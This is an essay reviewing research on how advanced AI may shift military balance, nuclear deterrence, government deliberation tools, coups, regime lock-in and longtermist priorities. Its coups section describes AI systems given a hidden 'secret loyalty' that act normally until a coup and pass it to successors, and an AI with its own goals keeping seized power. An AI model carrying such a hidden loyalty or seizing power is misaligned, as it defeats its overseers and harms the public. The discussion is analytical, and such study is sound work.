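Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that nuclear forces have been safe more because countering them is too expensive than because it is physically impossible. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker to keep up. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold for the country that leads in AI. In his example, interceptors fall to $100,000 each while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million. The leading country could then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, along with satellites and underwater drones to track submarines.

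The example requires the cost of an interceptor to fall a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000, which is more than he forecasts. A tenfold cut would only make an interceptor as expensive as the missile it stops.

Even a tenfold cut in costs looks ambitious on Pimpale's evidence, which comes from the accounts of two rocket companies. Research makes up 28% to 48% of their spending, and administration and sales another 21% or 22%. If AI made all of that free, production would still cost 31% to 51% of the original total, so costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from cheaper parts and production, and Pimpale thinks parts could become much cheaper. For example, a device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost over $100,000, though its components may cost only a few thousand.

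The outcome also depends on how fast the other side can respond. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, argues that nuclear deterrents probably only buy time, because a country without comparable AI could not strengthen its forces fast enough. Lalwani agrees that very rapid progress in AI could change her conclusion. But many responses are cheap, and huge projects such as a fleet of orbiting interceptors would be hard to hide. A country worried that its missile submarines were becoming easier to find in the ocean could even put them in a large lake. Fearon's chapter mentions Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

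A country with a modest lead in AI is unlikely to defeat a well-prepared nuclear power, though a lead of many years might be enough against one that failed to respond. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale reserves the term "decisive strategic advantage" for the ability to disable every other state's nuclear weapons at once without suffering unacceptable damage. But only nine countries have nuclear weapons, so a leader in AI could fall well short of that standard and still dominate many non-nuclear countries, unless a nuclear-armed ally protected them.

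### Slow adoption and quick imitation

Armed forces often take decades to make full use of a new technology. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, studied this delay with electricity, which, like AI, has uses almost everywhere. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, but British warships only began carrying radios in 1900, and the navy's worldwide network was still patchy in 1914. Germany did not fully equip its air force with radios until 1938. The US Navy took about 15 years to adopt radio properly, partly because senior officers disliked losing their independence at sea.

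The current wave of AI progress began in the early 2010s. Ding and Dafoe calculate that if AI follows electricity's timetable, its largest military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s.

That date is rough because it comes from the history of a single technology. Ding and Dafoe also note evidence that the delays are getting shorter. AI may shorten them further by doing some of the engineering and training that adoption requires, which electricity could not do. Adoption has already begun. The Irregular Warfare Center, a US Defense Department body, cites a 2026 analysis that found China was using AI to help manage warships and assess threats. However, AI can't make an admiral give up authority, and a technological lead of a few months is of little use to a navy that takes ten years to adopt the technology.

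Copying could also shorten a lead. Aschenbrenner believes China could steal the most important algorithms, or even a finished model, from poorly protected American laboratories. He sees this as a reason to improve security, but it is also a reason to doubt that any lead will last long enough to be decisive.

Stealing a model would not be enough, though. Ding and Dafoe found that armed forces benefited most from electricity when their country had many electrical engineers and factories. Russia had few of either, and in 1914 its army was so short of communications equipment and trained staff that German forces could learn its marching orders. Germany then won the Battle of Tannenberg, capturing 100,000 men. Russia did much better with submarines, which needed a smaller range of skills, so general backwardness probably doesn't fully explain why it benefited less from electricity.

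If AI is similar, a rival would need its own chips, power stations and engineers to make good use of a stolen model. China is far better placed than Russia was. Aschenbrenner estimates that China built about as much new electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. The country with the best AI might therefore not be able to build the most drones.

Pavel, Ke and colleagues at RAND explore eight scenarios for the world order in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, without assuming that one country will win. Fearon thinks a sudden "wonder weapon" or a large shift in the balance of power is too unlikely to justify an intensive arms race, but he expects AI to help in smaller conflicts over territory. For example, China might use better targeting to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan, and this advantage could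 matter a great deal if the defenders had no time to adapt.

### When both sides get stronger

Suppose two neighbouring countries, North and South, each have an income of $1,000 billion a year and equally strong armies. Each country's chance of winning a war equals its share of their combined strength. Either can use AI to double its army's strength for $20 billion a year.

| Who upgrades | North's chance of winning | South's chance of winning | Yearly cost |
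|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 50% | nothing |
| North only | 67% | 33% | $20 billion for North |
| South only | 33% | 67% | $20 billion for South |
| Both | 50% | 50% | $20 billion each |

If North upgrades its military, its chance of winning rises by 17 percentage points whatever South does, and the same is true for South. If upgrading costs 2% of income and each side thinks the gain is worth that, both will upgrade. They will then have the same chance of winning as before and be 2% poorer. Better AI can't raise both sides' chances, because the two always add up to 100%.

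The example leaves out how likely a war is. If both sides' new weapons make war more destructive, each may be more reluctant to start one, as happened with nuclear weapons. If the new weapons give an advantage to whoever strikes first, both countries become less safe. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, argues that leaders' beliefs about AI may matter as much as its actual capabilities. A government that wrongly thinks its rival will soon be able to destroy its nuclear forces might attack before then, or hand more decisions to automated systems that react faster than people.

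There would also be less time to correct such a mistake. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a sped-up history in which President Kennedy has only 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum over Cuba. His brother Robert, who took part in the actual negotiations, later wrote that even a 24-hour deadline would probably have led to a much riskier choice.

Something like the race between North and South is already happening with nuclear weapons. Kimball (2026) writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the United States, China and Russia are all upgrading their arsenals to close what they see as gaps in deterrence.

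### Defences that protect everyone

Some kinds of protection don't make anyone else weaker. If North gives its hospitals software that is harder to attack, South is no worse off, and both are safer if South installs it too. Vaccines and early detection of new diseases also help other countries, because an outbreak that one country stops can't spread to its neighbours.

These defences would be especially valuable if Fearon is right to worry more about terrorists and other small groups using AI to make biological or chemical weapons than about one great power conquering another. Even as rivals, the United States and China could both gain from preventing such groups from making these weapons.

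A defence can endanger other countries. A perfect missile shield would protect a country's cities, but it would also let that country attack others without fear of retaliation. Submarines that are hard to find can discourage attacks, even though they carry weapons that could destroy cities. If two rival countries both have submarines that would survive a surprise attack, neither has much reason to attack first, and neither has to fire quickly for fear of losing its weapons.

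Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks AI will give rival countries more opportunities of this kind. In *AI Prospects* (2025), he describes the pursuit of offensive military advantage as an obsolete and dangerous goal. AI would speed up design and production, so countries could deploy new systems quickly and cheaply, possibly including defensive systems on a scale they can't afford today. A country that could produce nearly everything it wanted at home would also gain less by seizing a neighbour's factories.

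Drexler also expects AI to produce large amounts of provably secure software, which comes with a mathematical proof that certain kinds of attack cannot succeed. Today such proofs take experts a long time, so few programs have them. If AI made them much easier to produce, power grids and hospitals everywhere could become harder to attack. But a proof would cover only the attacks its authors had described, and it would not stop a spy from bribing an employee. Drexler hopes that such software would also help rivals verify each other's promises.

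Uncertainty is another reason for rivals to cooperate. When weapons change every few months, neither side can be confident of winning a war, so each may prefer an arrangement that leaves both secure. But uncertainty can also frighten a government into attacking first, and Drexler's essay does not establish which effect would be stronger.

Aschenbrenner doubts that such an arrangement would last. A few months' lead might bring permanent dominance, so each side would be tempted to break the arrangement and would fear that the other was about to. His objection is weaker if nuclear retaliation, slow adoption and the need for factories keep a small lead from being decisive. A country would then gain less by cheating, and Drexler's proposals would be easier to carry out.

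## Better government decisions and tighter government control

Drexler's proposals depend on rival governments predicting each other's behaviour, agreeing on terms and checking that both sides keep to them. AI could help with all three. The same abilities could also help a government run its own country. They might help it serve citizens better, or they might let a few officials control citizens without needing much help from anyone else.

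Better decisions would be especially valuable if technology advanced faster but people still thought and acted at the same speed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares this to a version of the past century in which everyone was awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Fixed schedules can also slow institutions down. In 2020 the American drug regulator held its key meeting on Pfizer's COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

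### Forecasts

A forecasting system takes a question with a deadline, such as whether a ceasefire will hold until March, and uses news reports and records of similar cases to estimate a probability. Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

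In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published results from ForecastBench, which tests predictions only of events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have read the answers. Lower scores are better. Superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, scored 0.081, and the best language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The institute projected that models would match superforecasters around the end of 2026 if the trend continued.

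Those scores are averages over many questions, including routine ones about prices and economic data. A finance minister deciding whether to rescue a bank faces a single question with few precedents. She also wants to know what would happen under each policy, but nobody can score the forecast for a policy she rejects.

Errors can come from the news reports, some of which a hostile government may have planted, or from the choice of questions. A minister who asks only whether a dam will be ready on time won't learn that it will flood a valley. If all ministries use the same model, they will make the same mistakes and may take their agreement as confirmation.

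### Pooling what officials know

Governments often have the facts they need but fail to put them together. The 9/11 Commission found that several agencies each held clues to the plot, but a culture of restricting information kept any of them from seeing the whole plot.

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) recreated this problem on a small scale in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*. They put 414 people into groups of three and asked each group to choose the best of three job candidates. Everyone saw the same four facts about each candidate, and each member also saw two that the others didn't. Since each member's own facts pointed to a different candidate, members had to share their private facts to find the right one.

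In two thirds of the groups, OpenAI's GPT-5 followed the chat and rated how useful a message from it would be. If the rating was high enough, it summarised the discussion, prompted a quiet member or argued for another option. It was not told which candidate was best. Of the 46 groups without AI, 15 (33%) unanimously chose the right candidate. With AI, 26 of 46 (57%) did so when it wrote to each member privately, and another 26 of 46 did when it wrote to the whole group.

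This is a large gain from a few messages, but more than 40% of the groups still failed. Each group's members held six private facts about the best candidate between them. Groups without AI mentioned 1.7 of these on average, and groups with a shared AI mentioned 2.3. A group counted as right only if all three members agreed, and AI also made unanimous votes much more common, so part of the improvement may come from groups settling their differences rather than learning more.

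Benefits are harder to find when a decision has no correct answer. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), groups of three divided a total of $7,200 in real donations among charities. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement. Participants still preferred to have them, mainly because the discussion felt more inclusive, but neither the transcripts nor the surveys showed that people took part more equally. A government that judged such a tool by how much its staff liked it would therefore overrate it.

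### Terms that opposed groups accept

In the early 2000s the United States began to reconsider how it allocated donated kidneys. Patients, doctors and others affected helped produce a ten-variable formula that doctors and patient groups praised, but the process took 20 years. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* uses this case to ask whether AI could make such consultations faster without making them less fair.

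The best-known attempt is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, usually in groups of five. It works like this:

1. Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
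2. A language model drafts many possible statements for the group.
3. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The software counts the predicted rankings as votes and shows people the drafts that did best.
5. People rank these drafts and criticise the winner, and the machine uses the criticisms to write a new set.

In 75 groups, the researchers trained one member to write a competing statement and offered a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. The margin is modest, and a professional mediator might have done better.

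The machine also reduced disagreement. After people used it, the gap between the shares of a group that agreed and disagreed with a proposal grew by about eight percentage points on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. Nothing changed in groups that only read and rated one another's opinions.

However, views converged similarly when a human mediator's statement won, so the benefit may come from having a mediator, human or machine, who hears everyone privately. The AI's main advantage is that it takes seconds instead of minutes and could in principle read hundreds of opinions.

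Tessler and colleagues also ran an online citizens' assembly of 200 people representative of the UK population. Support rose on five of the nine questions the assembly discussed, although the evidence for the last three in the table is weaker.

| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
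| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers checked whether groups had shifted because the machine's statements leaned one way, and found no significant link. With this number of groups, the test could have missed a small bias.

#### How bias gets in

Bias is most likely to enter when the AI predicts how people would vote. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* warns that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English. Those people would then have less influence than others, even though each person's predicted vote counts equally.

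The designers also choose how to combine people's preferences. A rule that adds up everyone's satisfaction can pick a different statement from one that considers only the least satisfied person. In the experiments, minority opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements, which matched the minority's share of the group, and 36% in the revised ones. People will disagree about whether that is fair or too generous. The machine also doesn't check facts, so if everyone in the group believes something false, the statement may repeat it.

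Some critics doubt that agreement is the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes the scholar Volpe's argument that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should push people towards consensus. An article in Communications of the ACM criticises the researchers for never measuring whether participants came to understand or respect their opponents. Tessler and colleagues answer that people can endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. That is a reasonable defence of the statements, but participants' own positions moved too, and an official who wanted a particular result could try to use that effect.

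#### AI representatives

Even with an AI mediator, people have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) argues that human attention now limits how large these discussions can get, and proposes that AI representatives take part on people's behalf.

Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, gives reasons to doubt that AI systems can deliberate well by themselves. He reviewed 1,980 discussions, each among five AI agents, on 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. The agents were as respectful as people and justified their views about as well. But at the start, their opinions were only about a third as varied as people's. Discussion then moved the agents' views further apart, whereas it usually brings people's views closer together.

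He also used the Deliberative Reason Index to measure whether participants with similar reasons had similar preferences. The index compares the two similarities for each pair of participants. If two people's reasons have a correlation of 0.8 and their preferences 0.2, the gap is 0.6, and a group of just those two would score 1 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.2. With no gap, they would score 1. Discussion raised the agents' scores only slightly, and mostly on practical questions rather than ethical ones.

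Giving the agents different personas did not make them behave like people. A representative that had learned one person's views in detail might do better, but that person would still need a way to notice when it got those views wrong.

### Bargaining and treaty checks

Many deals fail because both sides hide what they would accept. Suppose a farmer would sell a field to a railway for $90,000 or more, and the railway would pay up to $110,000. If both bluff, they may abandon the deal even though any price between those figures would suit them. A mediator that heard both figures in confidence could propose $100,000. AI would make this cheap enough to do with thousands of landowners at once.

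But the farmer can lie to a machine as easily as to a person. If he says his limit is $105,000, the mediator will propose a higher price, and if both sides exaggerate enough, it will wrongly conclude that no deal is possible. The railway might also own the mediator, in which case landowners would be telling the other side the lowest price they would accept.

Treaty checks work differently, because the system looks for evidence that one side wants to hide. It uses satellite images, trade records and sensor readings to list suspicious sites. Suppose ten of a country's 10,000 factories secretly make banned weapons. A system that catches 99% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of innocent sites would flag about 110 factories, about ten of them guilty.

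The system would be very useful to inspectors, who could visit the 110 factories it flagged instead of all 10,000. But it would be dangerous if a president treated every flag as proof, because ten flags in eleven would be false. The error rates would also change, because a government that wanted to cheat could test its camouflage against similar software until the flags disappeared. And each side would want to know who had trained the system, in case it had been trained to overlook some violations.

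### Why Forethought wants these tools early

Forethought worries about a future in which AI changes little until it suddenly improves itself far beyond human ability. Governments would then have to make their hardest decisions with roughly the institutions they have today. If they already had better tools, they might be able to cooperate on a much larger scale.

Forethought also thinks people can influence the order in which these changes arrive, for example by investing more in some tools than in others. Only people working now can shape the earliest changes, whereas more people and a great deal of AI labour will work on later problems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that some solutions, such as agreements to share power, may be possible only beforehand. A country that doesn't know whether it will win has a reason to accept such an agreement in case it loses, but that reason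 disappears once it is clearly ahead.

The plan would fail if AI went from modest to overwhelming within months, because ministries would have no time to adopt AI tools. Forethought considers this unlikely, since technology rarely makes such large jumps and today's systems already seem close to powering useful tools. Because these tools could also mislead people, Forethought wants reliable ways to assess which ones deserve trust.

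### Clean water and politics

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama doubts that a lack of intelligence holds most governments back. In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, he describes an engineer at a leading AI company who suggested that advanced AI could soon bring clean water to struggling cities in poor countries. Fukuyama replies that engineers already know how to build a good water system, but residents don't want to pay higher bills, water workers fear for their jobs, shopkeepers don't want their street dug up, and the finance minister has other priorities. In some cities, armed gangs buy water where it is cheap and resell it at extortionate prices. He writes that a superintelligent machine might understand these obstacles but would have "no way of overcoming" them.

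This is a strong objection to anyone who thinks a good design is enough, but it goes too far. Fukuyama says that an implementation plan for a particular city is missing, and AI might be good at making such plans. Suppose clean water is worth $50 million a year to a city's residents and the new system would cost workers and shopkeepers $10 million. The gain would be enough to compensate everyone who loses. An AI mediator could work out who would lose what, suggest an order for digging up the streets and draft guarantees that the workers would believe.

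New technology can also avoid political obstacles. Mobile phones reached many places that state telephone companies had never connected. A cheap household purifier might likewise let people clean their own water without the finance minister's approval.

Neither answer deals with the gangs, who would lose their business and are prepared to fight for it. A city may need police who can't be bribed or frightened away. AI could provide something like that with cameras, drones and software that tracks money. But a government that could break up every armed gang could also break up every opposition party.

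### Ruling without other people's help

No ruler can collect taxes, guard a border or arrest opponents alone. In August 1991 the heads of the Soviet defence ministry, interior ministry and KGB tried to take power in Moscow. They failed within three days, partly because an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament.

Suppose a plot needs the cooperation of 20 commanders, and each has a 90% chance of going along with it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 cooperate is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If AI replaces all but two of them, the chance rises to 81%. Real commanders watch one another and often join whichever side looks likely to win, so their decisions would not be independent. But needing fewer people would still help the plotters, and fewer people could warn anyone.

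AI could also replace the people a ruler relies on to stay in power. Drones could do some of the work of soldiers and police, and software could read every message instead of the few that human censors have time for. If machines produced most of the country's wealth, a general strike would do the ruler little harm. He would need to control the data centres and power stations, but he wouldn't need to keep millions of workers content.

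Officials and soldiers sometimes misuse their power to refuse. Some officials will not work without a bribe, and soldiers sometimes overthrow elected governments. An AI clerk that issued every permit on time would help somebody trying to open a shop, but it would process a list of people to arrest just as promptly unless its developers had built in a limit.

#### How a small group could seize power

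Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the danger in *AI-enabled coups*. They are mainly concerned with AI that surpasses human experts in skills useful for taking power, such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. They describe three ways for a small group to use it:

- A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally.
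- Somebody inside an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty. The systems would behave normally in government offices and the armed forces until the moment of the coup. If those systems helped to build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on.
- A few people could get sole access to the strongest systems, which would give them the equivalent of a huge expert staff that nobody else could hire or question.

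One objection is that a coup of this kind would take a long time to become possible, because armed forces adopt technology slowly and people can still refuse to take part while they do most of the fighting. This is a good reason to doubt that such a coup could happen soon. It is less reassuring later on, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army did not intervene.

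Defenders could also use AI to uncover a plot or protect the systems the plot relied on. This works only if their AI is about as good as the plotters', which is why Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar emphasize access to AI so strongly.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that a plotter would have to trust the AI, because he couldn't easily use other people to control it while it seized power for him. If the AI had goals of its own, it could keep the power. This risk might deter a careful plotter, but an overconfident one could end up handing the country to the AI, which would be little better for everyone else.

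#### How long a regime could last

Dictatorships usually change when the dictator dies or the next generation stops believing in the cause. Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), a paper on Forethought's website, that advanced AI could remove both causes. A regime could store its goals as digital files and have AI systems that don't age pursue them. It could compare each new system with the originals and reject any that had drifted. They think such institutions could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

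The part about storage is the easiest to believe. Suppose each copy of a file has a one in 1,000 chance each year of an error at a particular point, and the regime compares all the copies once a year and keeps the majority version. With three copies, an error would survive only if two copies failed at the same point in the same year, a chance of about three in a million. With nine copies, five would have to fail, and the chance falls to about one in eight trillion. These figures assume that the errors are independent, which would not be true if one official had access to every copy and changed them all.

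Preserving a text doesn't settle what it means, though. A ruler who orders his systems to "protect the nation" leaves them to decide what counts as the nation after people have moved to other planets or copied their minds into computers. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that systems reflecting the founder's way of thinking could settle such questions. This would require engineers to know how to build AI that reliably keeps the goals they give it.

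The regime would also need to be safe from outsiders. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume an institution so dominant that no rival could overthrow it. The case for lock-in is therefore much weaker if nuclear weapons and slow adoption prevent any one country from dominating the rest, although a ruler might still keep control of his own country for a very long time.

Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, names lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his argument. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". The paper by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman is far more thorough, but it mostly shows what AI would make possible. Whether anybody would get enough power to bring about lock-in, and want to, is a political question.

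### Persuasion

A government that can change people's minds has less need to arrest them, but it may also be able to persuade them to get vaccinated or accept a fair compromise. The charity experiment by Parisi and colleagues gives some evidence of how such persuasion might go unnoticed. AI facilitators changed the share of money going to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points, although agreement within groups stayed about the same. Participants also reported more trust in the process under the conditions in which the AI influenced the result.

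A shift of that size would not matter much in one donation, but it could matter a great deal if one company's software were used in thousands of council meetings and pushed them all the same way. Parisi and colleagues found the shifts in an exploratory analysis, though, so other researchers should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the exact figure.

Whoever trains the system can make it more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people in the UK. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%. Both did more than tailoring the argument to the individual or using a larger model, but they also made the models' claims less accurate.

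This weakens the hope that the truth has an advantage in such conversations. The models persuaded people largely by giving them a lot of information, which most people have no time to check during a chat. A health ministry could use the same skill honestly by training its system for accuracy and accepting that it would change fewer minds, but a ruler facing an election would have little reason to do so.

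### Who can use the systems and who can check them

An AI system that predicts which villages will run short of water can also predict which ones will protest. Which use a government makes of it depends partly on who else has access to such systems, not on how accurate it is. If opposition parties, courts and journalists have systems of similar quality, they can test the government's forecasts, find out where the money went and answer its propaganda. If only the president's office has one, each improvement increases the president's advantage over everyone who is supposed to supervise him.

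It also matters whose instructions the system follows. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train AI to refuse to help with a coup, and want military AI to obey the law rather than one commander. This would restore some of the protection that soldiers provide when they refuse an illegal order. But whoever controls an AI's training can remove its refusals, whereas a soldier decides for himself whether to refuse. An AI that obeys the law also offers little protection against a ruler who can change it.

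Outsiders therefore need to be able to check what the system has learned and who has changed it. Inspectors could keep records of each round of training, check the system for secret loyalties, and compare the approved version with the one officials use. This access would conflict with security, because a laboratory protecting its model from foreign spies will let as few people near it as possible. Such restrictions would also suit somebody planning a coup.

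Publishing the model would solve that problem, but it would also let anyone remove its safeguards and ask for the kind of recipe for ruin Nielsen fears. It might be safer to give full access to a few independent bodies, such as a court, a committee of the legislature and a technical inspectorate, as long as the government can't appoint or dismiss all of them.

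## Survival, purpose and the use of vast resources in the long run

If independent inspectors kept a ruler from using AI to hold power forever, most of the people who benefited would not have been born yet. About 8 billion people are alive today. If humanity lasts another million years, with 10 billion people at a time living for 80 years each, about 125 trillion more will follow. Longtermism is the view that effects on those later people are among the most important considerations in choices made now.

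Longtermists rank AI's benefits differently because the effects of most benefits shrink over time. A malaria vaccine that arrives in 2035 instead of 2055 could save millions of lives, but people in the year 3000 would probably have one either way. Extinction would still matter then, and an early decision about who owns other planets might too.

### Existential security

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord uses "existential security" for a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. AI might help to bring this about, but building it is itself risky. Suppose that without superintelligence humanity would face a 2% risk of extinction every century from engineered diseases, nuclear war and other dangers. Suppose also that building superintelligence carries a one-time risk of 10%, and that if all goes well it cuts the later risk to 0.01% a century. These are the chances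 that humanity survives:

| Period | Without superintelligence | With superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 98% | 90% |
| 1,000 years | 82% | 90% |
| 10,000 years | 13% | 89% |

The gamble makes sense for somebody who cares about the next ten thousand years but not for somebody who cares only about the next century, though the figures are invented. Spending a century on safety work first would be better still if it cut the one-time risk from 10% to less than about 8%.

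The fall to 0.01% is the hardest part to justify. Aligned superintelligence, meaning a system that reliably does what its developers intend, could watch for new diseases, design defences and check compliance with arms agreements. But Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) warn in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that superintelligence might also discover a "doomsday device" that is cheap to build once invented. Preventing people from building one could require extreme global surveillance or a single authority able to overrule every state. A government could also use the powers that prevented extinction to establish a permanent dictatorship.

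People also can't leave all of this to the AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues against the common view that everything depends on alignment, because some dangers will arrive before there is an aligned superintelligence to deal with them.

### Safety against speed

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated what humanity loses by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10^13 stars. If each could support 10 billion people, 10^23 people could live there at once, and every second of delay would mean losing the equivalent of more than 10 trillion lives. If people could also live as software on computers powered by the stars, the loss would be about 10^29 lives a second.

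Bostrom concludes from this that reducing existential risk matters more than developing technology quickly. Suppose the stars remain usable for a billion years and each year is equally valuable. A delay of 10 million years would then lose 1% of the total value, and so would a one-percentage-point increase in the risk of extinction. He argues that a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, should accept a delay of more than 10 million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point.

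On the same assumptions, a two-year pause in AI development would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than two in a billion. If only the life expectancy of people now alive counted, the risk would have to fall from 10% to about 8.5% for the pause to be worthwhile. The thresholds differ so much because two years is a far larger share of a human life than of a billion years.

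The conclusion depends on several assumptions:

- An extra happy life counts just as much when trillions of others already exist. Bostrom thinks the argument survives if only a significant part of what matters adds up this way.
- People can settle other star systems. If they can't, there is far less to lose, although Earth alone could remain habitable for hundreds of millions of years.
- Later well-being counts nearly as much as present well-being. If its value fell by just 1% a year, the entire future would be worth about 100 times the current year, and reducing the risk by one point would justify a delay of about one year instead of 10 million.

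Bostrom allows for some discounting, but even a rate that economists would consider tiny would defeat the argument. Many philosophers reject this kind of discounting because it treats a person's suffering as less important merely for happening later. That is a strong reason to reject a large discount for time itself, but it doesn't show that anyone today can reliably change what happens in a million years.

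According to the online glossary entry *Astronomical waste*, Bostrom used the phrase to mean the loss from delay in settling space, but writers now usually use it to mean the loss if humanity never settles space or does so badly.

### Whether survival is enough

Bostrom advised utilitarians to minimise existential risk. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that improving the future may be about as important as ensuring that humanity survives. He multiplies the chance that humanity survives this century by how good the future will be if it does. He measures how good the future will be as a share of the best that people could realistically achieve.

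In his example, humanity has an 80% chance of survival, and a surviving humanity achieves 10% of what it could.

| | Chance of survival | Share of achievable value | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Extinction risk removed | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Quality perfected | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and a future in which it survives is 10% as good as the best possible one, then poor quality loses 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of the best possible future in expectation, and extinction loses 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The loss from poor quality is 36 times as large. Raising quality from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk of extinction.

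The table also shows that each improvement makes the other more valuable. Removing the risk of extinction adds 2 percentage points if the future will be mediocre, but 20 if it will be excellent.

For a survival chance S and a quality F, the ratio between the two problems is

S/(1 − S) × (1 − F)/F

If humanity has a 65% chance of surviving (S) and would then achieve 50% of what it could (F), falling short of that potential is 1.9 times as large a problem as extinction. If S is 99% and F is 1%, it is 9,801 times as large. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a supplement to MacAskill's essay, treats these as the ends of a reasonable range. The ratio can also fall below 1. If S were 50% and F were 80%, extinction would be four times as large a problem as falling short.

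#### Why a wonderful future might score only 10%

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live freely and happily, war has ended and nature has recovered. They think even this may achieve only a tiny share of what is possible.

The first of their two main reasons is scale. Humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so if value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the value of the best future.

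The other reason is that a single mistake could ruin an otherwise good future. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of the future may be a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. If each of five factors reached 80% of its best level, the future would have only 33% of its best possible value. If four were perfect and one reached 10%, it would have 10%. They point out that many past societies thought slavery was acceptable, so people in a rich and contented future could also be making a terrible mistake without noticing.

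Multiplying the factors is a choice, however, and averaging them would make a future with five scores of 80% worth 80%. Multiplying is reasonable when one good is worthless without another, as freedom may be to someone in constant agony, but it is less obvious that a happy and free society loses most of its value if its members are too alike.

#### What the percentages commit us to

Moorhouse and MacAskill define these percentages through gambles. A future is 10% as good as the best if it is worth as much as a gamble with a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction. Anyone who accepts MacAskill's figure should therefore prefer an 11% chance of the best future and an 89% chance of extinction to the future humanity can expect if it survives, though most people would surely refuse that gamble.

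Someone who thinks there is a low limit on how good the future can be has a reason to refuse, since a hundred billion happy people may already be close to that limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that most versions of this view are demanding in a different way. If good and bad things have separate limits, a civilisation spread across billions of galaxies could lose most of its value because of one star system's worth of suffering. If we instead subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit, a million galaxies of misery, a million galaxies of happiness and one extra happy star system would count as a mostly great future.

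These are real difficulties for a low ceiling, but having no ceiling leads to results at least as strange. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that someone who values resources in strict proportion to their quantity would give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and a 99.999% chance of extinction.

In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse cautions that a future only a hundred-thousandth as good as the best one need not be barren or joyless, because our own world with all the suffering removed might be no better.

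#### Whether anyone can improve the distant future

MacAskill considers this the strongest objection to his argument. A charity can pay for protective equipment against a pandemic without anyone's permission, whereas fair rules for settling space would need agreement among governments. Such rules may also not matter until AI is much better than people at designing them, so work done today could turn out to be useless.

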